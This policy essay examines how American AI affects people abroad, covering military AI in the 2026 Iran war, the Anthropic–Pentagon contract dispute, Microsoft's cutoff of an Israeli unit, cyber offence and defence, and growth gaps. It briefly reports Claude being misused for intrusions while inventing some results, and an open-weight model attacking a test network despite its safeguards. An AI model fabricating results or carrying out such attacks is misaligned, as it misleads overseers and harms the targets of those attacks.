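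The Iran war, which the United States and Israel began at the end of February 2026, shows how little outsiders can confirm about the military use of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and that some tasks now took seconds instead of hours or days, but he named no product. DefenseScoop wrote only that the military was "reportedly" using Maven and Claude, and Fortune (2026) credits the claim about Claude to the Wall Street Journal. A strike also hit a school, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation, as of March, of whether AI had played a part in it.

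The evidence about Venezuela is thinner. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says the Pentagon complained in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, which builds Maven, and the operation as the capture of President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the complaint came from a misunderstanding.

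Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. The value of that promise depends on how long they have to think. The United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If, hypothetically, 50 officers had each spent 12 hours reviewing those targets, they would have had 36 minutes for each one. With ten times as many targets, the same officers would have had less than four minutes per target, and tired reviewers might approve whatever the software proposed. Real reviews may have been longer, because armed forces prepare many targets before a war starts. AI alone did not make the bombardment possible. The United States bombed Iraq heavily in 2003 without any language models, and it still needs aircraft and missiles to hit the targets a model picks.

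In cyber operations, AI can carry out the attack itself. The Chinese operators who misused Claude in 2025 had it do most of the work. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a few of the roughly thirty attempted intrusions succeeded, and that people had to check the model's reports because it invented some results.

The last step would be fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Wittes (2026) wrote in March in *The Situation*, a column for the legal site Lawfare, that the American military does not currently use them.

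### Whose protection was under negotiation

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned him down the day before. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

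Much of the public argument was about whether AI companies should have any say in how armed forces use their products. The restrictions on surveillance, as worded, did not protect foreigners abroad. Amodei's statement rules out "mass domestic surveillance" and says Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The contract, as the court quoted it, prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance "of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

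OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the company's contract. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not for unconstrained monitoring of the private information of "U.S. persons". After criticism, the two sides added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring "U.S. persons or nationals", including through data bought from commercial brokers.

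These phrases differ slightly in whom they cover. "Domestic" might include a Kenyan student in Texas, but she isn't an American. Under American surveillance law, generally only citizens and permanent residents are US persons, so OpenAI's clauses probably exclude her too. None of the wordings protects the bookkeeper in Nairobi.

There is a reasonable case for putting citizens first, which justifies strict limits on a government at home but doesn't justify having none abroad. A government can prosecute and jail its own people, and one that could watch them all might never lose another election. Foreigners would suffer too if the world's strongest state stopped being a democracy. But the US government can do things abroad that it can't lawfully do to Americans at home, such as bombing people.

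OpenAI's terms give foreigners some indirect protection. The Pentagon agreed that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services without a new agreement. These agencies include the NSA, which does most of the Pentagon's interception of foreign communications. Any handling of private information must also follow directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. However, a new agreement could remove the first protection, and no foreigner can sue to enforce either. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither party would release the full contract, so outsiders can't check what else it permits.

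The restriction on weapons is different, because the people most likely to face American autonomous weapons are foreigners. Amodei justified it mainly by saying the weapons were not reliable enough, writing that Anthropic would not put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make them reliable. Foreigners therefore can't count on the restriction lasting once the weapons are reliable. OpenAI's contract forbids its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force at signing, and that models running only in the cloud can't power fully autonomous weapons.

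Wittes thinks the dispute over weapons was largely hypothetical, because the military had no fully autonomous system that it wanted Claude to run. Anthropic did not try to keep Claude out of ordinary warfare. Its general usage policy forbids customers from developing software for targeting or fire control, but ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions for certain governments. In March, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the military could replace them, so that American forces would not lose them during "major combat operations".

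Courts have split over the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. In September, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation.

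Neither case was about the people the military might use Claude on. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed Anthropic's likely financial losses against the military's need to choose its suppliers during a war. Even the brief from two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), addressed domestic surveillance.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, argues that those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war. It has a good point, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a private veto over lawful operations would be hard to justify to voters. But an Iranian can't vote in American elections or influence Anthropic. The best reason for a foreigner to want company restrictions is that they give someone outside the government a chance to refuse. The September ruling makes refusal riskier. Judge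 Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

One supplier, Microsoft, has acted on behalf of foreigners by restricting a military's use of its services. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He confirmed parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He did not name the unit, which the Guardian identified as Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. The figure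 of millions of calls a day comes from press reports.

Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it applies this principle "in every country around the world". The principle covers a Palestinian in Hebron who has never bought anything from Microsoft, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance protect only Americans or people in the United States.

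Who the customer was probably explains much of the difference in what happened to the two companies. Israel could complain, but it could not shut Microsoft out of American military contracts. Anthropic's customer was its own government, which could shut it out of those contracts and did so. Microsoft's decision is therefore good evidence that a supplier can refuse a foreign army, but only weak evidence that it would refuse the Pentagon.

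Microsoft also acted only after journalists exposed the surveillance. Its privacy rules kept it from reading the unit's files, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information Microsoft could not obtain itself. Reporters will find it harder to learn what a model does inside a classified American network.

The Palestinians may have gained little. According to Guardian reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have moved the data within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The New Arab reported that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from shifting elsewhere. A refusal would matter more if only one company sold a model able to analyse the calls, because the unit could not then go to Amazon. Concentration in AI could therefore make a supplier's principles far more effective,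 but foreigners would depend on that supplier keeping them.

### Protecting hospitals and power grids

Foreigners also need AI to defend themselves. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it has also halted health services and fuel pipelines. A shortage of skilled attackers used to limit how many attacks took place, but AI is removing that limit. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65.

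Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Attackers already knew about it, but the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

It therefore matters who gets a new model first. Suppose a model can find 50 flaws in a Kenyan power company's software. If the company's engineers have the model for eight weeks before criminals get an equivalent, and fix five flaws a week, ten will remain for the criminals to find. If both sides get it on the same day, the criminals can choose from all 50.

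A country without early access still benefits somewhat when others have it. When an American company uses a model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Mombasa gets the same update. The update doesn't help with a billing system that a local firm wrote, or with an old machine that nobody updates. It can make the old machine less safe, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

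Anthropic extended early access to Claude Mythos from the first partners to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy. That left out more than 170 of the United Nations' 193 members. The US government's June order then ended access for those fifteen countries less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced the expansion.

The European Union had trouble getting access too. By May, the European Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, and Sharecast News (2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to European governments, businesses and cyber authorities. Competition between suppliers evidently helps a customer as large as the EU, but Kenya can't expect two American companies to compete for its cybersecurity agency.

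Woodward and Rogoyski compare a state cut off from the best models to a poorly funded organisation with old computer systems, which faces stronger attackers but can't use AI defences. The attackers don't need an American company's permission to use AI. When the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, it once got all the way through a weakly defended company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

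Defenders in a state without early access can buy the models on public sale, but these may refuse to run some of the tests that defenders need. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, criminals could have the equivalent of a new closed model about half a year after its release. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and default passwords. A hospital should still install updates, change its passwords and keep backups offline, none of which requires a frontier model.

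The home state also has mixed motives for sharing. Computer attacks spread across borders, so the United States is safer if foreign hospitals repair their systems, but flaws in those systems are useful to its spies. The WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts in 2017, used an exploit stolen from the NSA. The agency had known of the underlying flaw in Windows and kept it secret for its own use. A government that decides which foreigners may use the best AI model for finding flaws faces the same temptation to leave them unrepaired, on a larger scale.

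### What could restrain the leader

American power over foreigners has limits today. Whether those limits would last depends on how large the lead in AI becomes. All claims about a decisive lead are forecasts, including Forethought's scenario in which the leader disarms all other military powers.

Nuclear weapons restrain a stronger country because it can't be sure of destroying them all. If a state has *n* warheads, and each has an independent chance *s* of surviving a first strike and reaching its target, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 100 warheads and a 10% chance for each, retaliation is almost certain. At 1% each, the chance is 63%, but at 0.1% it is under 10%. AI might reduce *s* by finding submarines, disabling communications or guiding missile defences. The formula may also overstate the chance of retaliation, because one breakthrough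 that exposed every submarine would defeat all the warheads aboard.

Nuclear deterrence would therefore survive a large lead in AI but might fail if the lead were decisive. Even now it protects few countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them has promised to defend countries such as Kenya. Deterrence also doesn't prevent lesser harms such as the interception of phone calls, because no state threatens nuclear war over them.

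The spread of technology has limited American control before. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. Open-weight models now have a similar effect. But diffusion can't restrain a leader with a decisive lead, because a decisive lead means that others don't catch up. Where diffusion does limit a leader's control, it also gives criminals access to dangerous capabilities.

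Alliances restrain the United States because it needs its allies' bases, chip equipment and diplomatic support. A leading country whose AI could build chip-making machines and run its army would need allies much less. Even before then, allies can't rely on special treatment, since the June order made no exception for them. Forethought thinks other countries might win access to the model's weights through threats, but they would have to make those threats while the leading country still had reason to fear them.

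International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. Armies obey it partly because their enemies might retaliate in kind, and that reason would disappear if the enemy could no longer fight. Military training, lawyers, courts and voters who care how their country fights would remain. The European Policy Centre cites polling in which 79% of Americans wanted humans to make final decisions on lethal force. Unlike the threat of retaliation, pressure from voters could survive a decisive lead, as long as the leading country stayed a democracy and its citizens could find out what its weapons were doing.

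The European Policy Centre does not think American assurances are enough, and wants multilateral commitments that outsiders can verify. If one country had a decisive lead in AI, verification could reveal that it had broken a promise, but nobody could punish it for doing so. Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democracies build the most advanced AI together, with fixed voting shares, so that the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. It also wants countries outside the coalition to receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Kenya would probably be outside the coalition, with no vote and no way to enforce the coalition's promises.

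## AI as an input to production

A country can fall under another's power without any threat of attack. AI does work that people are otherwise paid to do, so a country that gets far more work out of it can grow much richer than the others while trading with them peacefully. Social media had no such effect, and it would be hard to name a country that became rich or poor because of how early it got Facebook.

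### What stops when the service stops

The best measurement of what businesses lose when a platform shuts down comes from TikTok's shutdown in the United States, which lasted about 14 hours in January 2025, at the deadline for its Chinese owner to sell it. Donati and Fong followed about 30,000 businesses that advertised on Facebook and Instagram. The price of showing an advertisement there rose by 10% overnight and stayed higher for the following week, because advertisers moved their budgets to these platforms but the number of advertisements people saw hardly changed. Large advertisers raised their daily spending by about two-thirds and small ones by 26%. Many of the small ones cut back or left once TikTok returned.

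For most firms, an increase of that size is minor. A shop with sales of $100,000 and an advertising budget of $8,000 would pay $800 more, or 0.8% of its sales. Some firms depend on platforms much more heavily. After Facebook's outage in October 2021, the founder of a candle company in Colombo told Fortune (2021) that Facebook and Instagram brought in over 60% of the company's sales.

Estimates of what social media bans cost whole countries differ so much that they are hard to use. African Business (2022) reports that businesses put the cost of Nigeria's seven-month Twitter ban at $26 billion, or 6% of GDP. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated $251,000 an hour, or about $1.3 billion over seven months, a twentieth of the businesses' figure. The Independent's *Russia’s ban on social media cost its economy £3.1bn last year* reports a similar kind of estimate for 2023. All of these figures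 come from formulas rather than measurements of lost output.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect of losing an AI service by comparing Italian programmers with French and Austrian ones when Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day, usually 2.4%, fell by about half for two working days. It then recovered as Italians turned to tools to get round the block. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that, in a later version of the study, less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. It also warns that many of the programmers may not have been using ChatGPT before the ban.

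ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and few firms relied on it. The loss now depends on how much of the work AI does. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews workplace studies of programmers, in which the estimated effect of AI ranges from none to 40% more completed code changes. If the 40% estimate held for a software firm in Nairobi, losing AI would reduce its output from 140 to 100, a fall of 29%.

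A shutdown would be much more damaging to a firm that has replaced staff with AI than it was to the Italians. Suppose an accounting practice had ten employees and now does the same work with three and an AI model. Without the model, it could do only about 30% of its work until it rehired. Few firms have replaced staff on this scale.

Early access can also raise output. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines the large American firms that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while other firms and independent researchers could not use it. The chosen firms disclosed more software flaws, with no detectable fall in quality and no slowdown in repairs.

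### How a fixed lag becomes a large gap

During a shutdown, a country loses some output until the service returns. A country that always trails a few years behind may lose much more, depending on how fast the leader grows. If two countries follow the same path, one *D* years behind the other, and income grows continuously at a rate *g*, the leader's income is *e*<sup>*gD*</sup> times the follower's. With a five-year lag and 3% growth, the leader is 16% richer (*e*<sup>0.15</sup> = 1.16). With the same lag and 30% growth, the leader's income is 4.48 times the follower's (*e*<sup>1.5</sup>), because incomes double every 2.3 years at that rate and the leader is more than two doublings ahead.

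Delays in putting AI to work matter more for production than delays in getting the best model. A customer who switches from the best American model to an open-weight one falls roughly three to six months behind, and even at 30% growth a three-month lag makes a difference of only 8%. But a country may need many years to build the power lines, buy the machines and reorganise the firms that turn a good model into output.

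Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, estimates what such a delay could cost poor countries. He makes grants for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which published the model. It treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. If machines do a share *f* of the tasks, output is

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)<sup>*f*</sup> × (*AL*/(1 − *f*))<sup>1 − *f*</sup>

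where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* the number of workers and *A* their productivity. Every task is necessary, so while people still do half of them, adding machines soon stops helping much. As *f* approaches 1 that bottleneck disappears, machines can build more machines, and growth speeds up.

Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, which happens later where wages are low. In an example from the blog ChatGDP, a robot costs $50,000 a year. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would spend $48,000 more on the robot. Poor countries also pay higher interest on machines and have less reliable electricity. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, firms there will automate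 about ten years later.

His main scenario uses that ten-year lag. The leading economies, including China, take 15 years to automate everything, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. He then compares what happens if the other developing countries get the same boost without delay and if they get it ten years late. The boost adds 16 percentage points a year, so after 25 years the lag leaves average incomes in those countries at about a fifth of what they would have been, a difference of *e*<sup>1.6</sup>, or 4.95 times. He values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output. That is about $7,900 for each of the 5.4 billion people who live in those countries now, or nearly two years' average income.

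By the model's equations, the delayed countries' average income still rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with nearly $110,000 if they had no lag. A Kenyan could reasonably be delighted with that increase and still worry about other countries being so much richer.

The 18% growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Latham-Proença takes it from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines produce half their own value each year, wear out at 10% a year, and society invests 56% of everything it produces (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18). If society invested only a quarter, which is close to what the world does now, growth would be 2.5%. People would surely invest more if machines earned such high returns, but they would have to invest more than twice as much to reach 18%. Latham-Proença calls his central number too fragile to bet on literally,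 and he cites AI experts who forecast growth of roughly 5% in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly. A boost of three percentage points with the same lag would leave followers 26% poorer than they could have been, which is serious but much less than 80%.

The ten-year lag has better support. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. The slowest countries got the internet about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. However, once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries on average used it only 47% as intensively as Western ones. Latham-Proença adds a few years to the lag to allow for this. Rasmus Andersen, who read his draft, objected that many poor countries never completed earlier industrial transitions. Latham-Proença concedes that assuming they will complete this one is probably too optimistic.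 The model also leaves out trade and the ownership of AI, either of which could narrow or widen the gap.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his answer speculative and tentative.

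When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson thinks AI that can do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output to spend. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger, which he calls *superexponential growth*. In his simplest equation, *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), an economy's growth rate is a constant, *k*, times its current output. Suppose one economy starts at 150 and initially grows by 4.5% a year, while another starts at 100 and initially grows by 3%. The first would be 1.5 times the size of the second at the start, six times its size after 20 years (1,500 compared with 250), and 51 times its size after 22 years.

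Shortly after that, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so the equation can apply only for a limited period before land, energy or materials run short. The argument holds only if growth during that period is fast enough, and lasts long enough, to make a modest lead overwhelming. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges.

Trade makes the leader's task harder, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson reasons that the United States would first need more than half of world output to win. He thinks it could reach that share because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3,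 the United States would have about 70% of world output.

The British comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain's share of the world's population roughly tripled over those four centuries, so its output per person rose only about threefold relative to the rest of the world. A threefold improvement would make US output equal to the rest of the world's, or exactly half the total. Davidson could reply that AI workers would do what Britain's growing population did, but he would then be assuming that AI can replace people on a huge scale, and the comparison would no longer support his premise. The United States could also pass the threshold more easily by acting with its allies. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

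No country makes everything it needs, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chip equipment. Davidson imagines that output would fall to a third everywhere, leaving the American share unchanged, and that a fast-growing economy would soon recover. But the United States might lose more than other countries. If it had 60% of world output and fell to a third of that while the others fell only to half, each side would produce 20% of the original world total, and the United States would no longer have a majority. A gradual separation, which Davidson considers more plausible, would carry less risk of this.

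The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the last century. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. The Germans would have the robots, and might also keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for the business.

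He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The US government would have to forbid sales that would make Americans richer. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the economy. He is unsure whether even a great effort would work.

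As of 2026, Chinese companies publish models only months behind the best American ones, so knowledge of how to build AI is spreading quickly. But chips are spreading much less freely, and the November rule shows that the US government is willing to restrict where they go.

The spread of AI technology helps countries keep up with the leader only if they can use what they copy. Germany has factories, engineers and cheap credit, so it could use a copied robot design within a few years. Malawi could download the same design, but the robot might still cost 25 times as much as the worker, as in Latham-Proença's example. An AI leader may therefore be unlikely to outgrow other rich countries but much more likely to outgrow poor ones, even if it doesn't block them from copying its technology.

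### Who is gaining so far

The United States builds the best AI models, but people in many other countries use AI more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft report estimating that 16.3% of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, and the United States ranked 24th. Rich countries generally used it more than poor ones. These figures do not distinguish casual use from skilled work, so they are weak evidence about output. Firms in rich countries were also slow to adopt AI. In a late 2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly.

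Call centres are a better place to look for economic effects, because they sell customers in other countries work that AI can already do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. Only 10.8% of call centre workers there who change jobs move into technical support, software and similar roles, which typically pay between 7% and 13% more. About half move sideways into sales, clerical work or another kind of customer service, and usually take a pay cut.

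Reports on the Philippine industry are more positive. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, cites the industry association's figure of 1.68 million workers, up 4%. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), puts the 2025 increase at roughly 60,000 workers. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's growth.

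Both sets of figures could be right. Worldwide employment can fall while work moves from expensive countries to Manila, and the Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls. The association has an interest in sounding confident, but the industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to at most 2.14 million, counting a wider group of jobs. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious plan. He points out that industry totals can't isolate the effect of AI, since hiring might have been stronger without it.

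Whether AI destroys these jobs depends on how much more work customers order when it gets cheaper. In one study that Punongbayan cites, AI raised the number of problems that support workers solved per hour by 15%, and less experienced workers gained most. If customers then order 15% more help, employment stays the same. If they order only 5% more, companies need about 9% fewer people. Filipino workers also face a political risk that they have no vote on, because a bipartisan bill in the US Congress would discourage American companies from moving call centres abroad.

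### Where profits and taxes go

When a Kenyan clerk loses her job to an American model, the Kenyan treasury loses her income tax. Whether the treasury loses money overall depends on the price of the model. Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses an AI service to replace ten clerks who together earn $60,000 a year and pay $9,000 of it in income tax. Kenya taxes the bank's profits at 30% and takes 3% of the foreign supplier's sales, roughly the rate it introduced for foreign digital companies at the end of 2024.

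| | Clerks | AI at $20,000 | AI at $55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's extra profit | – | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Tax on that profit | – | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| Tax on the supplier's sales | – | $600 | $1,650 |
| Income tax from the clerks | $9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for Kenya's treasury | $9,000 | $12,600 | $3,150 |

If AI is cheap, Kenya collects more tax than before and could use part of the increase to help the clerks. If one supplier can charge nearly as much as the clerks cost, most of the money goes abroad, and Kenya has less to spend on the people who lost their jobs. Competition from open-weight models therefore matters to the treasury as well as to customers. The example leaves out sales taxes and assumes that the clerks find no other work. Kenya could raise its 3% rate, but the US government has threatened other countries with tariffs over such taxes.

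Data on where governments collect taxes from AI are scarce, but ownership is a clue to where future profits will go. The Council on Foreign Relations cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but 86% of AI start-ups, and receive 91% of venture capital. Some of the profits go to suppliers outside the United States, such as the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, but hardly any go to countries like Kenya.

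### Needing foreigners less

Facebook could not replace its foreign users, because it sold their attention to advertisers, and a company that wanted to sell soap in Kenya had to reach Kenyans. However little Facebook spent on these users, it lost advertising revenue if they left, and host governments could threaten to cut off its access to them.

American AI companies need foreign customers too, for now. But in the economy that Latham-Proença and Davidson describe, growth comes mainly from machines that build more machines, and much of what firms produce goes to other firms. If an AI company's American sales grew by 30% a year and its Kenyan sales by 3%, Kenyan sales that began at 1% of American sales would be about 0.1% of them after ten years. The company would still want the money, but the US government could close the Kenyan market at almost no cost to the American economy, so the fear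 of losing Kenyan business would no longer restrain the government.

Foreign workers could lose their bargaining power in the same way. Andersen points out that the few poor countries that caught up with the leaders used low wages to win export orders, then reinvested their earnings in factories. South Korea began with textiles and wigs. If machines take over the lowest-paid work, a country can no longer start there, and its low wages give foreign companies no reason to invest. Revelio Labs describes call centres as one of the most reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries, so a decline in call-centre jobs is an early and fairly mild example of this loss.

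This bargaining power might increase before it is lost. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and most of the world's manual workers and factories are outside the United States. When designs and management become cheap, people who can build things become more valuable. Latham-Proença accepts that if robots stay poor at physical work, developing countries could specialise in it, since they have many young workers. Their governments would then have a few years in which to bargain for data centres, training or a share in the ownership of AI companies. Once robots could do the physical work cheaply, these countries' labour would be worth much less in such negotiations.

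Even if AI replaced human workers, countries with copper, land or electricity would keep some bargaining power, because machines need these and the countries could charge for them. But a government can sell copper that most of its people had no part in producing. Zambia's copper might give its ministers influence in Washington, while a Zambian call-centre worker would have none there or at home.

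### The case for optimism

On a more hopeful view, if competition between companies keeps the price of AI low, most of the benefit goes to buyers, wherever they live. The bookkeeper in Nairobi pays $20 a month for help that might once have required an assistant, so she can take on more clients and charge them less. Her clients, who may never use AI themselves, then have more to spend on other things. Kenyans can gain in these ways without owning an AI company, just as they gained from mobile phones without manufacturing them.

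The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the countries that build the best models won't necessarily gain the most, because adopting AI well is fairly independent of developing it. India, for example, has a national system of digital identity and payments through which AI services could reach people quickly, though it is short of data centres and reliable electricity. The article also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. If he is right, even a country that missed the whole decade would lose almost nothing. His estimate is probably too low, since it predates models that can do a day's programming unaided. But rich countries' slow progress so far leaves others time to catch up.

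A country gains from selling abroad only if its customers can offer something in return. This limits another argument optimists make, that an AI-rich country would have to keep its foreign customers prosperous because producers need buyers. Americans sell software to Kenya in order to buy coffee, tea or other goods, now or later. If machines at home could supply nearly everything Americans wanted, Americans would gain little by selling to Kenya, however much Kenyans wanted to buy.

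Economists have a better argument, that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose a data centre can produce either $1,000 worth of drug research or $10 worth of translation in an hour. Its owner should use it for the research and pay a translator in Accra $9 for the translation. This protects the translator's job as long as computing power is scarce, but not her income. If more data centres brought the cost of machine translation down to 50 cents, nobody would pay her more than that for the same work.

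The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts disagree about prices, robots and growth, and the platform precedent offers little evidence on any of them. It shows how companies treated people who used their services to communicate. Even perfect treatment by Facebook would have made a Kenyan only slightly richer. With AI, a supplier could treat every Kenyan customer fairly and Kenya could still fall far behind because its firms lacked electricity, credit or trained managers. Kenya could also prosper with an indifferent supplier if its own banks, schools and power companies used the models well.
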